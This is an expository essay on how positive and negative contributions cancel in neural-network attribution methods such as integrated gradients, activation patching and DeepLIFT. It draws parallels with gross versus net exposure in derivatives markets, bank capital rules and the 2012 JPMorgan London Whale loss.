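# When positive and negative contributions cancel in interpretability attributions

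## How contributions are added into one attribution

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes and which of its parts are responsible. One of their standard tools is the attribution, a signed number for how much one part of a network or its input contributed to a chosen output. For example, a pixel might receive +0.3 toward the label "cat" in an image classifier, and a neuron might receive −1.2 toward the next word "Rome" in a language model. Researchers use these numbers to decide which parts to examine more closely, and they usually set aside parts with numbers near zero.

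Dropping a neuron because its attribution is near zero is risky, since the attribution is nearly always a sum. A neuron in the middle of a network affects the output along many routes, at many places in a text and on many different inputs, and the attribution method adds these effects into one number. Effects of opposite sign offset each other, so a neuron with large effects in both directions can end up with the same attribution as a neuron that does nothing.

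### Baselines and completeness

A contribution only makes sense by comparison with something. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the network as a function F of n input features and define attributions at an input x relative to a baseline x′, a second input that stands for the absence of whatever x contains. They suggest an all-black image as the baseline for an image network and a vector of zeros for a text model. The result is a list of n numbers, one per feature. These numbers should change with the baseline, because the baseline determines what they explain. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, point out that a calculation running from one photograph to another explains the difference between two outputs, while one that starts from a blank image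 explains the output itself.

The method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, integrated gradients, has this formula:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The derivative inside the integral is the slope of the output with respect to feature i. The method averages this slope along a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1), then multiplies the average by the change in feature i between those two points. It is still used, and not only for inputs. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) includes it among the comparison methods for scoring the internal components of language models.

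Integrated gradients satisfy a property called completeness, which requires the attributions to add up exactly to the change in output from the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This is an accounting identity that follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Sundararajan and colleagues note that economists had already used the same formula to divide a project's cost among its participants.

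A simpler method would use only the slope at the input, and one of their examples shows why that fails. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes by 1, but the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the simpler method gives x an attribution of zero. Integrated gradients instead average the slope along the line from baseline to input. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output, as completeness requires.

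Completeness fixes only the total of the attributions. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that there are infinitely many ways to split one number among n features. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of two inputs, so it changes by 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give the whole change to x₁, while another method, from the cost-sharing literature, gives each input one half. Both splits are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between them is somewhat subjective, though they argued that further axioms single out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to those uniqueness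 claims, and they supply other sets of axioms that do single out the method.

Completeness also doesn't require the attributions to share a sign. For example, the function F = 8x₁ − 7.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ has constant slopes, so with a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, integrated gradients gives attributions of +8, −7.5 and +0.5. These add up to 1, which is the change in the output.

### Net, gross and the cancellation ratio

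Write c₁, c₂, … for any set of signed contributions that add up to one reported number. The net attribution N is their sum. The gross attribution G is the sum of their absolute values. The cancellation ratio is G divided by the absolute value of N:

$$N = \sum_i c_i, \qquad G = \sum_i |c_i|, \qquad \text{cancellation ratio} = \frac{G}{|N|}$$

The contributions +8, −7.5 and +0.5 give N = 1 and G = 16, so the ratio is 16. The contributions +0.6 and +0.4 also give N = 1, but G = 1, so the ratio is 1. N alone does not distinguish the two cases.

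The positive contributions add up to (G + N)/2, which is 8.5 in the first case, and the negative ones add up to (G − N)/2 in absolute value, which is 7.5. The ratio equals 1 exactly when no two contributions have opposite signs. It has no upper limit and is undefined when N is zero, so when N is close to zero it is safer to look at N and G separately. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use "cancellation ratio" for a different quantity, 1 − |N|/G, which runs from 0 (no cancellation) to 1 (complete cancellation). In the first case, this is about 0.94.

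The gross figure has a property that the net figure lacks: it depends on how finely one divides the thing under study. Suppose that each contribution cᵢ is itself the exact sum of smaller parts cᵢⱼ. The triangle inequality says that the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$|c_i| = \Big|\sum_j c_{ij}\Big| \le \sum_j |c_{ij}| \quad\text{for every } i, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad G_{\text{coarse}} \le G_{\text{fine}}$$

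Splitting components more finely does not change N. It raises G and the cancellation ratio if any component contains parts of opposite sign, and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

This effect can be arbitrarily large. Suppose two neurons in one layer contribute +8 and −7.5, and a neuron in another layer contributes +0.5. Reporting by layer gives +0.5 and +0.5, so the gross attribution G is 1 and the ratio is 1. Reporting by neuron gives a ratio of 16 for the same network and input. Similarly, if a contribution of +0.6 in the pair +0.6 and +0.4 is the sum of +5 and −4.4, splitting it raises G from 1 to 9.8. Readers therefore can't interpret a gross attribution without knowing the level of detail at which it was calculated.

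The inequality requires contributions that add up exactly at every level. Not every method provides them, but Liu and colleagues prove that theirs does. They assign a contribution to each complete path from input to output and define the contribution of anything larger as the sum over the paths through it. The contributions of all paths that start at one input pixel add up to that pixel's integrated gradient.

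In finance, a netting set is a group of contracts that the parties may legally offset against each other. The term can also describe a group of contributions that an attribution method adds into one reported number.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream.

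Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block). An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and adds the weighted mixture of their contents to the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a simple nonlinear function to get its activation, then adds that activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

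Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a logit can be split into a sum of contributions. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) does this for a model with twelve layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons. If neuron u has activation aᵤ and adds the vector aᵤcᵤ, its contribution to a token's logit is aᵤ times the inner product of cᵤ with that token's output direction. The model rescales the residual stream just before computing the logits, and Oskin fixes the scale factor at its actual value so that the sum is exact. Counting each neuron and each channel of each attention head separately gives 46,080 components. Their contributions add up to N, which excludes only the contribution of the token and position embeddings, the vectors with which the residual stream begins.

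In this twelve-layer model, the negative contributions to the predicted token total about twenty times the net at the median. Across eighteen models, the median is seven times. The positive contributions must then total eight times the net, which makes the cancellation ratio 15, compared with about 41 for the twelve-layer model. Oskin then ranks the components by contribution and counts how many it takes to reach ninety percent of the total. The median count is 53 if the total is the net and 23,971 if it is the gross.

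Oskin concludes that the net contribution is the right measure and that the opposing contributions are mostly maintenance. On this view, the residual stream has to carry many things at once, and most of what the components add keeps it in order. The best support is an experiment in which a search finds a median of eight components that still produce the same token when all other components at that position are set to zero. This is good evidence that a small set can produce the prediction, but weaker evidence about what the other components do in the intact model, where they are all running.

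Researchers often explain a logit difference, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one, instead of a single logit. For example, if a text sends John and Mary to a shop together and then breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the natural choice is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend this measure because the effect of a component that raises all names equally cancels out. The logit difference is therefore a net figure by design. It can rise because the right answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's logit falls, and they advise checking the two logits separately.

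### Removing and replacing components

Adding up contributions describes a network as it runs. The alternative is to interfere with it and see what changes.

Ablation removes a component's output and measures the effect. The later layers still need an input, so the experimenter replaces the output with zero, its average over many texts, or its value on another text. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because an activation of zero has no special meaning in a network. Using zero also tends to put the later layers in a state that never occurs in normal operation.

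Ablating a component does not change the output by exactly the amount the component contributed. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 highest contributors in the twelve-layer model, the logit of the predicted token fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components received new inputs and their changed outputs partly offset the loss. Ablation is therefore a separate measurement from attribution, and its results need not satisfy completeness.

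The refinement inequality can fail for them as well. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit in which either of two components is enough to produce the output. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the behaviour. The gross effect is therefore zero when the components are measured one at a time and large when the pair is measured as a single unit, so the finer division gives the lower figure.

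Activation patching is a more selective kind of replacement. To find where a model retrieves a landmark's location, an experimenter runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one component's activation with the saved one, and records how far the logits move from "Rome" toward "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows which ones matter. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so patching components that deal only with those shared features has no effect, whereas an ablation would detect them too.

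Patching from the corrupted prompt into the clean one tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and patching the other way tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. In the circuit with two interchangeable components, only the second test finds them.

The choice of output measure also affects the attribution. Probabilities are a poor choice because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that work against the correct answer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that probabilities can miss these components.

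A patch or an ablation measures a component's total effect, which is the sum of its direct and indirect effects. What a head adds to the residual stream affects the logits directly, and also indirectly by changing the outputs of later heads and neurons. If a head directly raises the correct logit by 2, and later components respond by lowering it by 1.8, patching the head will show an effect of 0.2. Kramár and colleagues point out that a component at any token position but the last has no direct effect, because the model computes the next token from the final position.

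A variant called path patching changes only what one component passes to one other component. It can distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching: A affects the output only through B, or A affects the output directly while B also takes A's signal as input and amplifies or cancels it.

### Where the adding happens

A single published number may have passed through several sums, one inside another:

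- Over the inputs to a neuron. A neuron's activation depends on a weighted sum, and its terms usually have both signs. Oskin finds cancellation far more severe here than at the output. About a dozen upstream components account for ninety percent of a neuron's net input, against many thousands for ninety percent of its gross input.
- Over paths. Two later layers of 100 neurons each already offer 10,000 routes from one neuron to one logit, and the neuron's attribution is the sum over all of them.
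- Over components. The figure for a layer adds up its heads and neurons, and the figure for a head adds up its channels.
- Over token positions. The same neuron operates at every position in a text. Kramár and colleagues count each position separately, which for the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and a prompt of 1,024 tokens means 2.7 billion neurons to score. A summary per neuron adds these back together.
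- Over prompts. A head that contributes +2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half has an average of zero. A neuron that responds to one particular name nearly vanishes from an average over many names, without any opposing effect at all.

An author can take absolute values at any of these stages, but anything summed earlier remains net. For example, "gross attribution by head" may use the absolute value of each head's average effect over a thousand prompts, after its positive and negative effects have already offset each other. To specify the level of detail, an author therefore has to state which sums came before the absolute values as well as which components were counted.

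### Three reasons for a small net figure

Suppose a method gives a neuron an attribution of 0.1 on a task where other neurons score 5 or more. The neuron may have only weak effects, say +0.06 and +0.04. It may have strong effects that oppose each other, say +10 and −9.9. Or the estimate of 0.1 may be wrong, and the true attribution may not be small.

The gross attribution G distinguishes weak parts from strong opposing ones, since it is 0.1 for the weak pair and 19.9 for the strong pair. But it can't distinguish real cancellation from estimation error. Suppose the true effects are +10 and −9, for a net of 1, and the method overstates the negative effect by a tenth. The estimates are then +10 and −9.9, the same as in the case of real cancellation, and the estimated net is ten times too small. Kramár and colleagues describe this failure in attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation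 of activation patching. When the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small relative error in one of them can shrink the estimated total by orders of magnitude. Strong opposing parts and a large relative error in the total are therefore likely to occur together.

An estimate can also be wrong when no contributions cancel. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a single input and a single effect, but estimating that effect from the slope at x = 2 gives zero.

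Completeness offers a partial check on such errors. Integrated gradients approximates an integral with a finite number of steps, and one can compare the sum of the attributions with the actual change in output. In a test on an image classifier, Liu and colleagues found a gap of 1.8 percent of the output change with 128 steps and 0.2 percent with 512. But the check covers only the total, and errors in individual contributions can cancel. For that reason, in another network, they also tracked how each path's contribution converged as the number of steps grew. For attribution patching, a more direct check is to run the actual patch on the component and see whether the output changes.

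## Gross and net exposure in derivatives markets

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of oil. Its value to one party is the negative of its value to the other. A bank that trades derivatives has thousands of these contracts, and it is owed money on some and owes money on others. Both totals are very large, and regulators and accountants have spent decades deciding when a bank may report only the difference.

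### Close-out netting

Suppose bank A has two contracts with bank B, one worth +100 to A and the other −90, and B goes bankrupt. If the banks have an enforceable close-out netting agreement, A terminates both contracts, values them at current prices and combines the values into a single claim of 10 against B. Without one, B's administrator can demand the full 90 that A owes, while A must claim the 100 it is owed alongside B's other creditors. A's exposure is 10 with netting and 100 without it. If creditors recover 40 percent of their claims, A loses 6 with netting and 60 without it.

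In the notation used for attributions, N is 10, G is 190 and the cancellation ratio is 19. In finance, "gross" is narrower than G. Gross exposure counts only the contracts with positive value to A, here 100, because A can't lose money from B's bankruptcy on a contract where A owes B money.

Whether two contracts belong to the same netting set is a legal question. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, describes the practice in its *Quarterly Report on Bank Trading and Derivatives Activities* (2026). Most of a bank's contracts with a given counterparty fall under one enforceable agreement. But some are governed by the law of a country whose courts might not respect netting, and others have non-standard paperwork. The bank has to leave these out of the netting set and count each one in full if its value is positive.

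A bank can't offset one counterparty against another either. At the end of March 2026, US banks held contracts worth +2,947 billion dollars to them and contracts worth −2,829 billion. Subtracting one from the other gives 118 billion. The OCC puts their net exposure at 325 billion, nearly three times as much, mainly because money that a bank owes to one firm is no protection when a different firm defaults. (The comparison is rough, since the figures come from reporting forms with slightly different coverage.)

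Derivatives are in zero net supply because every long position has a short position on the other side, as Avdjiev, McGuire and von Peter (2025) point out in *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics*. Netting the values of all the world's derivatives therefore gives zero. That total is correct, but it doesn't help anyone work out who loses money when a bank fails.

### Notional amount, market value and credit exposure

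The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, collects worldwide statistics on over-the-counter derivatives, which the parties trade directly with each other instead of on an exchange. It publishes three measures of the market's size, and the largest is about 250 times the smallest.

The notional amount is the reference sum in a contract. Avdjiev and colleagues give the example of a company that borrows 10 million dollars at a floating interest rate and worries that the rate will rise. It enters a swap in which it pays a fixed rate on 10 million dollars and receives the floating rate on the same sum. The notional amount is 10 million dollars, although neither party ever pays it. The parties to most currency derivatives do exchange the notional amount, and in a credit default swap, which insures against a borrower's default, it is the potential payout.

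The gross market value is the cost of replacing the contracts at current prices. A swap is worth nothing when the parties sign it, then gains value for one of them as rates move. The BIS adds up these values without offsetting positive values against negative ones.

Gross credit exposure is the market value that remains after netting. The name is confusing because "gross" has a different meaning in "gross market value". *Introduction to the BIS derivatives statistics* (Gruić, Son and von Peter, 2025) explains the difference in two footnotes. In "gross market value", the word means before netting contracts with the same counterparty. In "gross credit exposure", it means before subtracting collateral, but after netting contracts wherever the law allows.

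| Trillions of dollars | End of June 2025 | End of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notional amount | 846 | 844.6 |
| Gross market value | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Gross credit exposure (after netting) | about 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Reduction from netting | 86.4% | 85.3% |

BIS's *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* (2025) gives the notional amount and market value for June. ISDA's *Key trends in the size and composition of OTC derivatives markets* (2026) gives the netting percentage for that date, from which the 3.0 trillion follows. The next edition, *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), is the source for the December column, the most recent worldwide data. ISDA, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, is an industry body with an interest in showing that netting works, because many of its more than 1,000 member institutions save capital through it.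 But it takes these figures from BIS data, and anyone can check that 3.4 is about 15 percent of 22.8.

US banks' exposure was 3.1 trillion dollars before netting and 291 billion after, a reduction of a little over 90 percent, according to Newsroom America's (2026) summary of the OCC's release for the second quarter of 2026. Since March, the gross figure had risen by 3.6 percent while the net figure had fallen by 10.6 percent. Worldwide, both rose during 2025, but gross market value grew by 29.5 percent and credit exposure by only 13.2 percent, according to ISDA. So a reader with only one of the two series can't infer the other, or even tell whether it is rising or falling.

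Collateral reduces the exposure further, but its total can also mislead. In March 2026, US banks held collateral worth 139.6 percent of their net exposure, but some of that exposure could still have been uncollateralized, because the OCC counts everything a counterparty has posted, including any excess over what it owes. Collateral from hedge funds was 723 percent of the exposure to them, while for the OCC's category of companies and all other counterparties it was 111 percent. A bank can't use a hedge fund's surplus to cover an airline's default, and the 111 percent is itself an average that could include firms with no collateral at all.

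### The disclosure table

International accounting standards set a stricter test for offsetting than the law of close-out netting does. To show only the difference between an asset and a liability, a company must have a right of offset that it can enforce today, in ordinary business as well as in bankruptcy, and must intend to settle the two together. A typical close-out netting agreement fails this test because the right to offset arises only when someone defaults. US standards let a company offset derivatives under such an agreement even if it does not intend to settle them together. The same portfolio can therefore look many times larger on a European bank's balance sheet than on an American one's.

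The two standard-setters tried to agree on a single test and failed. In 2011 they settled for requiring a similar table in the notes to the accounts, through amendments to the international standard IFRS 7 and a matching US update, both in force since 2013. For the contracts worth +100 and −90, with B having also posted securities worth 6 as collateral, bank A's table for the asset would look like this:

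| | International standards | US standards, offset chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gross amount | 100 | 100 |
| Amount offset on the balance sheet | 0 | 90 |
| Net amount on the balance sheet | 100 | 10 |
| Covered by a netting agreement but not offset | 90 | 0 |
| Collateral | 6 | 6 |
| Remaining amount | 4 | 4 |

The balance sheets differ by a factor of ten, but both tables begin at 100, end at 4, and show every subtraction in between. IFRS 7 also caps the deductions at the amount on the balance sheet, so surplus collateral on one item can't make another look safer, as it can in the OCC's collateral ratio.

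### Offsets in the capital rules

A bank also needs capital against what its contracts might be worth later. A contract worth 10 today may be worth 50 by the time the counterparty fails, and whether netting helps then depends on how the contracts' values change in the meantime.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank capital, at first dealt with this in a rough way. Its older method started with an add-on for each contract, a percentage of the notional amount that stood for possible future growth in exposure. It then gave partial credit for netting:

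$$A_{\text{net}} = (0.4 + 0.6 \times \text{NGR}) \times A_{\text{gross}}$$

A_gross is the sum of the add-ons, and NGR, the net-to-gross ratio, is the current exposure after netting divided by the current exposure before netting. Suppose the two contracts are interest rate swaps, each with a notional amount of 5,000 and three years remaining. The add-on rate for that maturity was 0.5 percent, so each add-on is 25 and A_gross is 50. The NGR is 10/100, or 0.1, which makes the multiplier 0.46 and A_net 23. The bank adds this to its current net exposure of 10 to get 33. Without netting, the total would be 100 + 50 = 150.

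The 0.4 is a floor. If the two contracts offset each other perfectly today, the NGR is zero, but the bank still has to count 40 percent of the add-ons. This simple rule keeps part of the gross amount in the net figure without a model of how prices move together.

The NGR is calculated from current values, but the formula uses it to predict future changes. If the contract worth +100 were an interest rate swap and the one worth −90 were a bet on oil, the NGR would still be 0.1, although there is no particular reason to expect a change in one to offset a change in the other.

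The Basel Committee published a replacement in 2014, the standardised approach for counterparty credit risk, or SA-CCR. It keeps full netting for current exposure, where the offset is a matter of law. For future exposure, the credit that a bank gets depends on how closely related the contracts are:

$$\text{exposure} = 1.4 \times (\text{current net exposure} + \text{potential future exposure})$$

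Contracts on interest rates in the same currency offset each other fully if they fall in the same maturity band (under one year, one to five years, over five years) and partly if they fall in different bands. Two different credit indices, which are baskets of insurance on many companies' debts, offset each other partly. An interest rate contract and an oil contract don't offset each other at all, and the bank simply adds their add-ons. Take the same current values of +100 and −90, no collateral, and suppose that each add-on is 25 and that the two contracts gain from opposite market moves:

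| The two contracts | Combined add-on | Exposure under SA-CCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate swaps, same currency and maturity band | 0 | 14 |
| Rate swaps, same currency, one to five years and over five years | 19.4 | 41 |
| Two different credit indices | 21.2 | 44 |
| A rate swap and an oil contract | 50 | 84 |

With these add-ons, the older formula gives 33 in every row. The third row is the surprising one. SA-CCR treats each credit index as 80 percent correlated with the credit market as a whole. The parts of the two positions that follow the market cancel completely, but the parts specific to each index do not, and they combine to

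$$\sqrt{(1 - 0.8^2)(25^2 + 25^2)} \approx 21.2$$

A bank with equal and opposite positions in two credit indices keeps 42 percent of the gross add-on of 50, even though most people would call the correlation between the indices high.

### JPMorgan's loss in 2012

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least 6.2 billion dollars on positions of this kind, long in some credit indices and short in others. The bank's own management task force published a detailed account in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published another, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, in March 2013. The title refers to the "London Whale", the nickname that other traders gave to a JPMorgan trader in London because of the size of his positions.

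The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its Synthetic Credit Portfolio held credit derivatives, mostly on indices. A trader who buys protection on an index is short and gains when investors become more worried about defaults. A trader who sells protection is long, collects premiums and gains when investors become less worried. The portfolio began as a short position meant to offset losses elsewhere in the bank during a credit crisis.

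At the end of 2011 the bank's management wanted the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total that determines how much capital a bank needs. The obvious way was to sell positions, but the traders estimated that even a partial sale would cost about half a billion dollars, so they added offsetting positions instead. They kept large short positions in indices of riskier companies and sold protection on indices of safer ones, particularly a series called IG9. The premiums from selling protection helped pay for the short positions, and the two sides were supposed to balance. According to the Senate subcommittee, the portfolio's net notional amount grew from 51 billion dollars at the end of 2011 to 157 billion three months later.

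The two sides did not balance, for at least two reasons. They were insurance on different companies, often over different periods, and the traders had based the ratio between them on how the indices had moved in the past. When credit markets improved in early 2012, the short positions lost more than the long positions gained. Avdjiev and colleagues call the general problem basis risk, the risk that a hedge's payments don't match the losses it should cover.

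The second reason was the portfolio's size. It had become so large in some indices that the traders couldn't buy or sell much without moving the price against themselves, and other firms noticed and took the opposite side. Past correlations were unreliable by then because JPMorgan itself was one of the main influences on the prices.

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the best-known summary of trading risk. The OCC describes it as the maximum expected loss over a set period at a set confidence level. In the common version, a bank calculates how each of a set of past market moves would affect its current portfolio, then finds the loss that only a small share of them would exceed. For each move, the bank adds up gains and losses across all positions, so VaR is a net figure, and any two positions that moved in opposite directions in the past reduce it.

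In January 2012 the portfolio pushed both the Chief Investment Office and the whole bank over their VaR limits. At the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model, which halved its VaR from 132 million dollars to 66 million and ended the breach. The bank's task force later found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff had to update by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which the designer had intended. That error probably halved the volatility in the calculation. In April the bank published an average first-quarter VaR of 67 million dollars for the office. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to 129 million.

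Netting alone probably did not hide the risk, because other net measures showed it. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisories across five such measures in the first four months of 2012. One of them, the gain or loss from a tiny uniform move in credit spreads, was over its limit by more than 1,000 percent in April. Another calculation, the comprehensive risk measure, gave a possible loss of 6.3 billion dollars in a year. A risk manager in the office dismissed this figure as "garbage", but the portfolio eventually lost almost exactly that amount.

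The comprehensive risk measure also allowed long and short positions to offset each other. But it was a capital measure for credit portfolios, designed to include the ways such offsets fail, such as when one company defaults or the gap between two indices widens. The warning in this case therefore came from a net figure that accounted for the offsets better. The net notional amount, the crudest net figure, also tripled in three months, which should have been alarming enough.

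Many of the failures had little to do with netting. When the portfolio breached its limits, managers raised them or questioned the measures. The traders valued positions at the favourable end of the range of market prices, and the bank later reduced its reported first-quarter income by 459 million dollars after tax. The subcommittee also found that the bank had left its regulators poorly informed about the portfolio. The task force's first finding was poor judgment and execution in the office, and its second was that oversight had not kept up with the portfolio's growing complexity.

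Netting was still partly to blame, as the task force's complaint about limits shows most clearly. The limits applied to the Chief Investment Office as a whole, with none specific to the Synthetic Credit Portfolio or to its size in a particular index. The traders could therefore add tens of billions on one side, describe this as balancing the other, and never meet a limit on how much of IG9 they owned, which was what eventually trapped them. A cap on gross positions in each index would have required no model and no assumption about correlations. It might have stopped the strategy in January or February. It might equally have been ignored like the other 330 warnings, so it seems fairer to call the netted measures a contributing cause than the main one.

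JPMorgan's offsets failed because they relied on two prices continuing to move together. Close-out netting played no part in the loss, since no counterparty defaulted and no court refused to enforce an agreement. Netting also doesn't depend on correlation. If A's contracts with B are worth +100 and −90 to A when B fails, A's claim is 10, regardless of how correlated the contracts' values were the year before.

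### When a net figure is the right one

Gross figures can also mislead. Avdjiev and colleagues note that people often read gross market value as a measure of counterparty risk, but that it overstates this risk because the parties will net their positions. The notional amount is even more misleading. A dealer who wants to get out of an over-the-counter swap often signs a second swap in the opposite direction, which eliminates the dealer's market risk but doubles the notional amount. On an exchange, the same pair of trades would close the position.

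Central clearing has a similar effect. Suppose B holds a swap worth +100 with A and an identical one worth −100 with C. B has no interest rate risk, but it could lose up to 100 if A fails, because the two contracts are in different netting sets. If a clearing house becomes the counterparty to everyone, B's two contracts are both with the clearing house and net to zero. B is safer, provided that the clearing house doesn't fail. But each trade between two dealers becomes two trades with the clearing house, so a naive count of the notional amount goes up. ISDA reports that clearing houses were on one side of 78.8 percent of interest rate derivatives by notional amount at the end of 2025, and that correcting for this double-counting lowers the minimum share of cleared trades to 64.9 percent.

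The net figure is right when the offset will still work in the situation the figure describes, so there is no general reason to prefer the gross figure. A regulator who looked only at the 845 trillion dollars of gross notional amount would focus on the wrong risks. For credit exposure, the relevant situation is a default, and lawyers can check in advance whether a netting agreement will hold. For market risk, it is a period of market stress, when correlations estimated in calmer periods may be wrong. SA-CCR follows this division fairly closely, allowing full offset for current values and partial offset for future changes.

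One reason to publish the gross figure alongside the net one is that small changes in contract values can change the net figure a lot. Suppose bank A has contracts worth +100 and −90, and bank B has a single contract worth +10. Both have a net exposure of 10. If the positive contracts gain a tenth in value and the negative one doesn't change, A's net exposure doubles to 20 while B's rises to 11. In March 2026, US banks' contracts with positive value were worth nine times their net exposure, so a one percent change in those contracts, with no matching change on the other side, would have moved the net figure by about nine percent. A valuation error would have the same effect as a real change of the same size, and attribution patching has the same weakness.

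## Input features that oppose each other inside a neuron

A single neuron is the smallest unit of a neural network in which contributions can cancel. It adds its weighted inputs before applying the nonlinear function, so inputs that push in opposite directions offset each other before the neuron produces an output. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever the sum is negative, so strong evidence for something, combined with slightly stronger evidence against it, can produce the same output as no evidence at all.

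### A network that returns the smaller of two inputs

DeepLIFT, a method that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input. It then passes the differences back from the output to the inputs, layer by layer, and satisfies completeness. It has two alternative rules for nonlinear functions, called Rescale and RevealCancel. A very small network shows where Rescale falls short:

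$$o = \min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$$

With inputs of 5 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, the one hidden neuron receives 5 − 3 = 2 and outputs 2, so the network returns 5 − 2 = 3.

A small increase in i₁ raises the first term and the hidden neuron by the same amount, so the slope of the output with respect to i₁ is 0. The slope with respect to i₂ is 1. Multiplying each slope by its input gives attributions of 0 and 3. Integrated gradients gives the same result because i₁ is larger than i₂ along the line from (0, 0) to (5, 3), so the slopes don't change.

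Rescale also gives the same result. It divides the change in the neuron's output by the change in its input, here 2/2 = 1, and uses that ratio to pass on every input's contribution. The hidden neuron therefore receives +5 from i₁ and −3 from i₂. The network subtracts the neuron's output from i₁, so the total is 5 − 5 = 0 for i₁ and −(−3) = 3 for i₂.

The attribution of zero to i₁ is the sum of +5 by the direct route and −5 through the hidden neuron. It is defensible for small changes, since raising i₁ from 5 to 6 leaves the output unchanged. But setting i₁ to 0 would lower the output from 3 to 0, as would setting i₂ to 0.

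RevealCancel treats the neuron's positive and negative inputs as two separate groups. It measures how much each group changes the neuron's output when it arrives first and when it arrives second, then averages the two:

| | Arrives first | Arrives second | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive inputs (+5) | ReLU(5) − ReLU(0) = 5 | ReLU(2) − ReLU(−3) = 2 | 3.5 |
| Negative inputs (−3) | ReLU(−3) − ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(2) − ReLU(5) = −3 | −1.5 |

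The averages add up to 2, the neuron's output. Since the network subtracts that output, i₁ gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and i₂ gets 1.5. For any two positive inputs to this network, each gets half the value of the smaller input.

The Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players, averages over orders of arrival. Calculating it exactly requires every possible order of the inputs. RevealCancel is fast because it uses only two orders, however many inputs a neuron has. The drawback is that inputs in the same group share the group's credit in proportion to their size.

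Shrikumar and colleagues also tested RevealCancel on simulated DNA. They generated sequences of 200 letters and inserted motifs, short patterns to which the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind. One output of their network had to detect whether both motifs were present, so it needed both inputs, as the min function does. For this output, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 motif a score of zero or less in sequences that contained both motifs, but RevealCancel never did.

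### Two neurons held at zero

RevealCancel still ends with one number per input, and this is not always enough. A simple counterexample comes from Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*. Their network computes XNOR, a function that returns 1 if two binary inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. One set of weights that fits their description is

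$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

When both inputs are 1, each hidden neuron receives +1 and −1 and outputs zero. The output of 1 comes entirely from the constant term, or bias. Multiplying slopes by inputs gives both inputs an attribution of zero, because software conventionally sets a ReLU's slope at zero to 0. Integrated gradients also gives zero, because the two inputs rise together from the baseline and keep both neurons at zero throughout. Rescale passes nothing back to the inputs because neither neuron's output changes from its baseline value.

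RevealCancel detects the conflict inside each neuron. It credits x₁ with +0.5 and x₂ with −0.5 in one neuron, and does the reverse in the other. Adding these credits across the two neurons gives each input a total of zero.

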